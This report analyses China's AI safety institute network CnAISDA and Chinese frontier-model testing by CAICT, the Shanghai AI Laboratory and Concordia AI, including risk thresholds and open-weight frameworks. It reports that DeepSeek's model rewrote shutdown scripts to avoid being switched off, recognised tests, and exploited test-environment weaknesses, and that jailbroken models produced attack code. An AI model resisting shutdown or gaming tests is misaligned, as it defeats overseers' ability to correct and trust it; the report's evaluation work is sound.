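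The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, began with £50 million a year. It says it now receives £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff. The American centre had an operating budget of $15 million in 2026, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considered far too little for its duties. CnAISDA, like the Canadian and French networks, can draw on its members' existing staff. The difference between CnAISDA and the British institute therefore partly reflects how staff are counted, since CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have plenty of engineers. But those engineers answer to their own employers, and CnAISDA has no known budget to commission work from them.

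Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute can examine leading models before release. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they have found major safety gaps in every model they tested and share the results with the developers, who try to fix the problems. The institute has also published findings from two years of tests, announced in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

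The American centre relies on voluntary agreements. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre evaluate models before deployment. It is uncertain how much the public will learn from these evaluations. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

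Several members of CnAISDA test models, but there is no public record of CnAISDA testing one itself. The American centre, by contrast, has assessed a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Canada and France belong to the International Network, whose members run joint tests.

CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China abroad, whereas foreign representation is only one of several duties for the other institutes. The British institute shares its findings with allies. The American centre has a more combative brief that includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Canada and France have been members of the International Network since it began. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has joined, although it has the clearest diplomatic role of the five.

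### What CnAISDA has done since the launch

In July 2025, CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, its first major public activity after Paris. None of the conference's main forums or plenary sessions had previously focused explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Yao, Xue and three foreign winners of the Turing Award: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI considered his warning significant because CAICT advises on policy and helps write standards.

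The session also produced an updated version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies first signed in December 2024. CAICT and its industry alliance had run that project before CnAISDA existed, so CnAISDA mainly gave it a larger audience. At other conference panels, Chinese and foreign experts discussed technical ways to verify international AI agreements and what might go wrong when many AI agents interact. According to AI Frontiers, many people in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

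CnAISDA was much less visible at the next international summit, in Delhi in February 2026. China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris and made fewer announcements, possibly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. A vice minister of science and technology spoke for the government. Wang Jingyu, a Tsinghua researcher, joined the delegation as an expert and attended an official side event on the science of frontier safety, a natural role for an AISI. I-AIIG's report of the trip (2026) gave Wang's affiliation as the university institute and did not mention CnAISDA.

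But the network was still active. Its website was online in April, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, consulted the site for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). On 18 July CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. I-AIIG described the meeting in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

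The topics were more technical than in Paris. Yao divided the dangers of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control during long tasks and "cognitive erosion", and presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing. His Tsinghua colleague Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a "maturity model", a scale for judging how well an organisation manages AI safety. Participants also discussed whether countries could accept one another's standards. All the research came from individual members, and I-AIIG reported no joint project or agreement at the end.

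CnAISDA's public record for the seventeen months between the Paris launch and that meeting is thin. There appear to be no published tests or research reports in its own name, and no announcement of a director, a budget or a new legal status. It may do more in private, since closed meetings and advice to officials leave few traces.

### Expert concern and a seat abroad

Singer and colleagues call the creation of CnAISDA a significant victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophe. They also think the government supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. Both claims can be true because they concern different people's motives, but it is harder to tell whether either group has got what it wanted.

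The experts' concern seems genuine. Several had signed warnings about extreme risk well before an institute was in prospect, and they put existential risk into the Paris initiative when other countries were playing it down. Their influence is more doubtful. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed an early test: whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety at that summer's Shanghai conference, and whether concrete commitments would follow. The published summary of Premier Li Qiang's speech closely matched what he had said the year before, and the revised company commitments mentioned risks in "frontier fields" without specifying them. That October, the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on risks of global scale.

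The following year brought signs that the experts had gained influence, but these have other possible explanations. Xi warned publicly about loss of control, though the rapid improvement of Chinese models, among other causes, may have prompted him. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, both featured on CnAISDA's website, became chair and vice-chair of the standards committee's working group on AI safety, but each already held a senior post that qualified him for the job. If CnAISDA had become an important voice in domestic policy, one would also expect outsiders to mention it when they ask who is in charge of AI safety in China. The Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* treated that question as unanswered in July 2026, and its summary named the CAC, the NDRC or "somebody new" as the possibilities.

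The view that CnAISDA is mainly a way for China to gain a place in international AI safety forums would better explain its English-only website, its launch in Paris and its lack of testing staff. But China did not need an AISI to attend summits. It had already taken part at Bletchley and in Seoul, and a vice premier led its delegation to Paris. It did lack a place in the technical work of the International Network, and CnAISDA does not seem to have secured one.

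Some of the obstacles lie outside China. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisation. The listing makes technical exchanges with BAAI legally awkward for Americans, though it does not forbid conversation. Countries that want to cooperate can also approach members directly, as Singapore did with BAAI, and may see little reason to go through CnAISDA.

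In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that CnAISDA would soon lose its role to the world AI organisation China had proposed that summer. That organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), was established in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding countries, and the UN secretary-general attended the signing ceremony, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA held a more modest meeting on the evening of 18 July.

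The prediction was only half right. WAICO has become the more prominent of the two, but I-AIIG continued to describe CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with AI safety research institutions. None of the WAICO founders that China Economic Review named, such as Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, was among the first ten members of the International Network. CnAISDA, a small network based at Tsinghua, is probably still the more convenient channel for talks with British or Singaporean model testers.

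## Who tests Chinese models for severe risks

CnAISDA has published no tests in its own name, so most public evidence about dangerous abilities in Chinese models comes from separate tests by CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Nothing public suggests that any of the three can make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The CAC can block a public launch, but the tests in its filing procedure mostly concern content, and providers run those tests themselves.

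### How a test is organised

CAICT's 2026 round of safety tests was voluntary. CAICT drew up a list of tests and invited companies to register. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. CAICT attracts companies partly through the AIIA, the industry alliance. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the results are weak evidence about companies that did not take part.

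Testers can download open-weight models and test them without the developer's involvement. For closed models, they usually rely on an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send questions to a model on the developer's servers. This is called black-box testing because the tester sees the model's answers but not its internal workings. The developer may also have added filters, known as guardrails, which can make the model look safer than it would be without them.

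| Tester | Who chooses the risks | How the tester gets models | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, with the AIIA | CAICT | Companies register; open models are available to all | Scores and ratings, mostly without model names |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The laboratory, using a framework it wrote with Concordia AI | Whatever developers release or offer through an API | Technical reports |
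| Concordia AI's risk monitor | Concordia AI | Whatever developers release or offer through an API | Risk trends for named model families |
| Concordia AI's test for DeepSeek | Concordia AI | DeepSeek's API | A report on a named model |
| A research centre led by the industry ministry | The centre, with companies and experts it recruits | Not announced when recruitment began in July 2026 | A recruitment notice |

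### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 with a broad range of topics, including "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity" (as translated in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). Both are closely related to loss of control, since a model that seeks power or is hostile to people might resist correction.

The results CAICT published in 2025 covered much less. The 8 May update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. All 15 models in CAICT's hallucination tests made things up more than 10% of the time. Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, then corrected himself in 2026 because he had missed a detailed test of coding models. Concordia AI nevertheless agreed that the published results had narrowed to hallucination and the security of coding models.

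The coding test is CAICT's most useful published work on a frontier risk. It covered 15 open-source models from three companies: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from the GLM series of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released the ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November. Concordia AI summarised the scores for three kinds of task:

| Task | What the user wants | Result |
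|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Attack code, requested in ordinary language | Non-experts got working code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | A malicious rewrite of existing code | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | A description of existing code | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse |

When testers used more advanced prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the best grade.

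These scores show that many open coding models would help a novice write malicious software in 2025. They don't show how much damage the novice could do, because code that runs on a test machine may fail against a defended network. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied this with PACEbench, a set of tests with several connected machines and real defensive software. Seven frontier models solved some simple tasks with a single flaw but did much worse in complex networks, and none got past the real defences. PACEbench concluded that these models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. This is compatible with CAICT's findings, which measured models' willingness to help rather than their ability to complete an attack.

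CAICT named the three companies but published most of its scores without saying which models earned them. The two high-risk models could be both of the DeepSeek models tested, or two of Alibaba's nine. A hospital or bank choosing a model can't tell from the totals alone which ones to avoid.

If a report doesn't name the model it tested, other laboratories also can't repeat the test, and outsiders can't see whether the developer later fixed the fault. For example, CAICT reported that a 2025 Chinese reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) produced 200% more harmful content, or three times as much, when users tried to induce it. Without the model's name or the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether the problem was serious.

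CAICT presumably leaves out the names to keep companies willing to take part, which is reasonable because it can't compel them. It has occasionally named a model, however. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk, so the finding concerned content rather than severe harm.

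Consistent with this record, CAICT said in its November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign testing methods overlap, but that foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The report left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them in Shanghai that summer.

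CAICT made its largest revision to the benchmark, version 2.0, on 10 February 2026. The original covered content safety, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. CAICT added tests for sectors such as energy, finance and transport, and for newer products such as agents. It also added a section on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

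CAICT's engineers have to design tests for these subjects now that they are in a government-backed benchmark, but companies have not necessarily taken those tests. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. They included coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for developing large models, and a measure of how much coding an AI can do by itself. That spring, Concordia AI could not say when CAICT would test the frontier risks systematically and publish the results.

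### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for a much wider range of severe risks than CAICT has in its published work. Its first broad assessment, in July 2025, covered seven areas:

1. Cyberattacks.
2. Biological and chemical risks.
3. Persuasion and manipulation.
4. AI research and development that proceeds without human control.
5. Strategic deception and scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people supervising it.
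6. Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines.
7. Collusion between AI systems.

For each area, the researchers compared the test results with two thresholds, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. Developers can release models below the yellow line, in the "green zone", with routine monitoring. Models between the two lines need stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

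No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and scheming, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Persuasion was the area of most concern, with most models in the yellow zone because they were effective at changing people's minds. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. They said a firmer judgement would need more detailed study of how an attacker might use the models.

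A headline that no model crossed a red line can obscure the uncertainty about biology and chemistry. A multiple-choice test can show that a model knows a lot of virology, but whether that knowledge would help someone make a weapon depends on what the person already knows and which steps are hardest in practice. The classifications also depend on where the laboratory set its thresholds, so another tester could agree with every score and still put a model in a different zone.

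In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The researchers said AI was advancing so quickly that they had to reassess the risks often. They focused on five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. All the 2025 results predate several stronger generations of Chinese models.

Building its own models gives the laboratory an advantage as a tester. Paul Triolo, Graylin and colleagues write that a thorough evaluation may need saved versions of a model from different stages of training, data on its internal activity, and an understanding of how safety training changes its other abilities. People who have trained large models know how to work with these. At the 2026 World AI Conference, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, described testing a model's abilities, safety and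 use of tools throughout its life cycle, instead of once before release.

But the laboratory can fully apply this expertise only to its own models and those of developers who cooperate. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand early access to closed models from companies such as Alibaba or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. It also competes with the developers it might test, so a company could reasonably hesitate to show it an unreleased model.

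Triolo sees a division of labour in which institutions in Shanghai build much of the testing infrastructure and those in Beijing decide which risks matter and why. The division is not strict. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing works on theory but has also developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests covering autonomous agents, AI for science, robots and catastrophic risks, and the Shanghai laboratory helped write the risk framework that its researchers apply.

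### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025 to track how risks change over time, which occasional tests can't do. The first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It looked at cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

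In each area, Concordia AI gives a model a capability score and a safety score. Capability benchmarks measure what the model could do if misused, such as whether it can exploit a software flaw or correct errors in a laboratory procedure. Safety benchmarks measure whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. A risk index combines the two scores and is high for models with high capability and low safety.

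As a simplified example, suppose that the index were the capability score multiplied by the share of safety points the model failed to earn. (Concordia AI's own formula may weight the scores differently.) A model with a capability score of 40 and a safety score of 80 out of 100 would have an index of 40 × 0.20 = 8. If its successor had a capability score of 60 and the same safety score, its index would be 60 × 0.20 = 12. The risk would have risen by half without any weakening of the safeguards. The developer would have to raise the safety score to about 87 to bring the index back to 8.

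In 2025, Concordia AI found that reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models, but about the same on safety. Over the year, the highest risk index on record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This record reflects the riskiest model to date, not the average one, so it can only stay level or rise. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then improved, while the biological index of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. The GPT and Claude families from the United States had low risk indices throughout.

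The safety scores also depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. Concordia AI used two sets of harmful biological questions. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15% of models did so, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by publishing only the more favorable result.

Some of the safety tests measure loss of control indirectly. One, MASK, tests honesty, because a model that lies might also misrepresent its abilities or conceal what it has done. Only four models scored above 80 in 2025, and 30% scored below 50. Dishonesty is a plausible warning sign, but many models that give dishonest answers in a test would never try to escape human control.

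In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that the trends had diverged during the first quarter, with safeguards against misuse improving and safety against loss of control stagnating. This would make sense if developers focused mostly on training models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is relatively easy to train and check because a developer can collect dangerous questions and reward the model for declining them. Training a model to be honest about its own actions during a long task is harder. Chinese regulators also already require refusal tests for illegal content but have no equivalent for deception.

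In August 2026, a few weeks after launching version 2.0 of the monitor, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A large rise is plausible given the rapid progress in AI that year, but its size is less certain because any changes to the tests or formula in version 2.0 would also affect it.

### A test that DeepSeek paid for

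The most detailed recent test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. The two organisations agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms address the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester that wants more customers still has a reason to be lenient. A second team could repeat much of the work, since Concordia AI used only black-box access through an API.

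The assessment covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The researchers also tested the April version of the same model, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol for comparison. They found that DeepSeek's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. DeepSeek's model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might make it easier to correct laboratory experiments or interpret DNA sequences.

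The DeepSeek model's safety had improved substantially since April, but it depended greatly on guardrails. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. People who download the model's weights do not automatically get DeepSeek's guardrails, so the results without guardrails are more relevant to open use.

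Concordia AI checked the records of its tests and found that the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, so it advised caution with the results. The 40% figure could be too low if the model behaves better when it knows that people are watching, or too high if it treats an obvious test as a puzzle with nothing at stake. Concordia AI also found that, in a small number of cases, the model looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

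AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a similar finding about shutdown a month earlier. A Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than earlier versions but could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit weak monitoring and, in long tasks, obey deceptive instructions.

### A second benchmark from the industry ministry

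In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under MIIT, began work on a safety benchmark. The centre invited companies and experts to help build it, and said that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). This was striking because CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, had released its own expanded benchmark only five months before.

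The new benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories. Automated tools will stress-test models and send them large numbers of unusual inputs, under human supervision. The tests will look for hallucination, data leaks and jailbreaks.

The CAC's content standards also list 31 risks, so the centre may have taken its list from there. A benchmark based on existing rules would suit the centre's stated purpose of helping industry comply with requirements. If the list does come from the standards, "value alignment" probably means agreement with officially approved values more than reliable obedience to human control. Neither weapons nor loss of control is among the six dimensions, though tests of jailbreaking would be relevant to misuse.

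Foreign governments and researchers also test Chinese models. The Center for New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) urges the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release.

### How far the tests agree

Chinese testers agree most about cyber misuse. CAICT found that open coding models gave novices working attack code, and Concordia AI found that many models had weak safeguards against jailbreaks. PACEbench found that models could not complete realistic attacks in 2025, and Concordia AI reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek a year later. But DeepSeek's model was behind the best models of its time, so that conclusion can't be extended to the strongest models of late 2026.

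In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory was unsure whether most models had crossed its early-warning line for biological risk. Concordia AI soon reported that four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at correcting laboratory protocols. Both results raise concern, but neither team measured whether a novice with a model could make a dangerous organism. CAICT's published results add no evidence on this.

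Results on loss of control are the hardest to compare because the testers measured different things. The laboratory tested whether models could copy themselves or scheme, and placed most of them in its green zone. Concordia AI included honesty among its measures and found a sharp rise in the highest risk. Both findings could be correct, since a model could be too weak to copy itself and still be dishonest. Checking whether two testers disagree requires comparing their results for the same model, which is impossible with CAICT's results because it doesn't name the models it scores.

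### Whether any test has changed a release

No public evidence shows that a Chinese tester's result has stopped or delayed a model's release. Most developers publish too little for outsiders to see such an effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

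Testing is somewhat less neglected than the low percentage suggests, because the count includes models from years when few developers anywhere tested for frontier risks. Companies may also have tested models privately. Several people in China told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions leave laboratories less computing power for testing. That may be true, but Chinese companies want the restrictions lifted, so they have a reason to emphasise this effect.

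Some companies changed how they released models in the autumn of 2026. In September, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks but still planned to publish the model's weights. Moonshot acted amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking, and no public evidence links its decision to a particular outside test.

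DeepSeek offers the best evidence that testing affects what companies do. On 3 December 2026, a week after Concordia AI published its assessment, the company issued a risk policy that requires separate approval for releasing a model online and for releasing its weights. The policy, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), fits Concordia AI's finding that the model was much less safe without guardrails. But a company is unlikely to write a 12-page policy in a week, and DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment itself. It may have planned the test and the policy together, or known the results long before they were published.

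The model's version number, 0813, appears to be a date in August, about three months before Concordia AI published its results. If so, the assessment came too late to affect that release. DeepSeek could use it when deciding about the next one, but would still make that decision itself, whatever an outside tester found.

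## Risk thresholds for dangerous capabilities and open-weight release

A test result can hold back a release only if someone has decided in advance how much danger is acceptable. Several AI companies write these decisions down as if-then commitments, which require the developer to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

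The main Chinese risk thresholds are in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 and revised a year later. They offer it as a voluntary model for other developers.

### From a risk to a release decision

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* covers four kinds of risk. According to the project's web page, misuse comes from malicious outsiders, loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine human control, accidents from mistakes by operators or models, and systemic risks from AI spreading faster than institutions can adapt. The framework also distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system resists people, from passive loss of control, in which human oversight gradually weakens. The laboratory tests for several signs of active loss of control, such as self-replication, but none of its seven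 areas of testing measures passive loss of control or accidents.

The 2026 version has six stages, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues also use in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a companion document for open models:

1. The developer identifies how its model could cause severe harm.
2. It adopts thresholds, the yellow and red lines.
3. It analyses the model throughout its life. Before training, it predicts the model's abilities from the planned scale. It then tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards.
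4. It places the model in the green, yellow or red zone.
5. It adds the safeguards that the zone requires and assesses the remaining risk, repeating this until the risk is acceptable.
6. Risk committees and review boards check that the other stages happen.

A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Each scenario combines the setting in which someone uses the model, the source of the threat and the abilities the model would need.

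The biological red line is easy to cross if read literally, because even a good textbook lowers the barriers a little. Developers have to decide how much help counts as crossing it, and two careful developers could reach different answers.

### Help with a cyberattack, step by step

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's 2025 test report, shows how the method works for cyberattacks, beginning with two threat scenarios. In the first, an attacker with some knowledge uses a model to exploit known software flaws faster. In the second, the model carries out the attack with very little human guidance.

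In the first scenario, each model attempted 40 professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and finds a hidden string of text. DeepSeek's R1 did best, solving 10. Most of the puzzles the models solved had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less, but models also solved one that had taken people 42 minutes and another that had taken 132.

For the second, the researchers built 15 scenarios with realistic targets and allowed five attempts at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with about 42 out of 100, and R1 scored 13. No model could complete an attack that required moving from one compromised network into the next, and none got past a well-maintained firewall.

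The researchers put all the models in the green zone for cyberattacks, which means a developer can release them with routine monitoring. Because a yellow line describes a scenario, R1's 25% score on the puzzles was not enough to determine its zone. Someone also had to judge whether a model with these skills made either scenario realistic, and the failures in the longer attacks probably had a large influence on that judgment.

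Suppose, for illustration, that a successor completed the whole attack chain in four out of five attempts and got past the firewall in two. An unskilled criminal could then name a target and leave the rest to the model, so the second scenario would be realistic and the model would belong in the yellow zone. The developer would have to check users' identities, filter requests and answers, and oversee where customers deploy the model.

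The result can also depend on how the tester runs the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 5% of the puzzles when it answered directly and 17.5% when it could reason first. A developer therefore needs a margin between its highest measured score and the threshold, in case someone else gets a higher score from the model. Companies' frameworks differ on the size of this margin, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. They also differ on how often to test, and on whether a developer facing an intolerable risk should delete a model's weights or only pause its development.

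### The AI-45° Law

The laboratory's thresholds are based on the principle that AI capability and safety should improve at the same rate, which Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards AI-45° Law*. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, the ideal path is a 45-degree line. A model whose capability improves faster than its safety falls below this line, towards the yellow line and then the red line.

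The "law" is a recommendation, and Yang and colleagues think the field is far from following it. They use the term "crippled AI" for the powerful but weakly protected systems that result. They cite red lines from a statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Andrew Yao helps convene. The statement named five dangers: autonomous self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

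Yang and colleagues do not define a unit for either axis, so the angle has no fixed meaning. Suppose capability and safety both rise from 40 to 60 points, which follows the diagonal. If another tester counts each capability point as two, capability rises from 80 to 120 while safety still rises by 20. The slope falls from 1 to 0.5, so the same model now violates the law.

Equal growth in capability and safety also doesn't close the gap for a model that starts out unsafe. With hypothetical scores of 50 for capability and 20 for safety, a 30-point gain in each leaves the gap at 30. Yang and colleagues allow some departure from the diagonal "within a defined range", but give no figure for it. They also don't say whether a developer below the line should slow down or only work harder on safety.

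In its cyber tests, the laboratory calculated a model's safety score as one minus the share of puzzles it solved, so R1, which solved 25%, scored 75%. By this measure, a model that was excellent at finding flaws for defenders and refused all criminal requests would still look unsafe. To follow the law, a developer would have to make its models more capable in general but worse at hacking. Concordia AI's risk monitor avoids this problem by scoring dangerous capabilities and safeguards separately.

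Until someone settles these questions, the law is mainly useful as an argument for spending more on safety as models improve, and developers cannot use it to decide whether to release a particular model.

### When the developer can't take a model back

The yellow-zone safeguards all depend on users accessing a model through its developer. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't check who is using them, add a filter or withdraw the model. A company that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later.

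The problem now affects models at or near the frontier. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

In November 2026 Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai published the companion framework for open weights. Its main principle is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. In practice the zones work differently:

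| Zone | Model that users reach through its developer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine release with monitoring | Publish the weights, if the versions that others may make are also acceptable |
| Yellow | Identity checks, filters and control over deployment | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer only an API while evaluating the weights |
| Red | Suspend development or release | Suspend release; if the danger appears afterwards, rely on hosting platforms and other outsiders |

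Tse and colleagues also add a fourth factor to threat analysis, societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. For instance, a model's biological knowledge is less dangerous if companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. Including resilience is sensible, but it is hard to assess for a model that people can download and use anywhere. A developer that judges resilience by conditions in China or the United States may release a model that other countries are much less ready for.

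Most of the additional work comes before release, starting with the training data. A developer can remove dangerous material so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences now available, but it is incomplete because a user can supply the missing information through a search tool.

The developer should also estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between the model with and without its safeguards. This gap tends to grow with model size. After training, the developer attacks its own model as a hostile user would, by retraining it on harmful examples or editing its weights. Ordinary tests may badly underestimate what a modified model can do. In one line of research the framework cites, retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods meant to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

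Tse and colleagues consider four groups that might make such changes: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. The largest models need expensive hardware to run and retrain, which limits how many people could alter them. But a professional team can remove the safeguards once and post the result for everyone else, so the cost of altering a model is a poor guide to how many people will eventually use the altered version.

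The developer then compares the model with what is already available, because a release that adds nothing to existing tools adds little risk. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, every developer can call its own contribution small. Tse and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness when they warn that small increases in risk can add up. They recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend but do not say who should carry them out.

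Zone decisions depend on a "holistic judgment" of all four factors. No fixed score, retraining budget or number of attempts moves a model from green to yellow, so a developer that tests lightly could sincerely report a green result.

The framework also commits Z.ai to very little. Three of its eight contributors work at the company, but it consists of recommendations and contains no specific promise by Z.ai. The best evidence of Z.ai's intentions is its staged release of GLM-5.3, which began three months earlier. The company let selected security partners test the model first and published the weights last. Z.ai will at least find it harder to explain a future release without such tests now that it has put its name to the framework.

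Tse and colleagues seem mistaken to leave loss of control out of the list of risks. They see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but in Concordia AI's own test of DeepSeek's model, published the same month, the model resisted shutdown far more often without its guardrails, which a download doesn't automatically include. One benchmark is far from conclusive, but the result is a good reason to include loss of control.

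### The argument over openness

In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying argued that open AI models are safer because more people can examine them and find their faults. Bengio warned that criminals can also misuse open models.

Chinese scholars have since developed Fu's side of the argument. Wang Zhe and Xue Lan wrote in a 2025 article that openness can help safety, and Fu Hongyu and Peng Jingzhi made a similar case the same year. As Tse and colleagues summarise the reasoning, openness lets outsiders find and fix biases and security flaws sooner, makes test results more credible through wider review, and lets auditors verify what they would otherwise have to take on trust. Some research on how models work internally is also impossible without the weights. Tse and colleagues add that these benefits depend on someone having the skill to find a fault and act on it.

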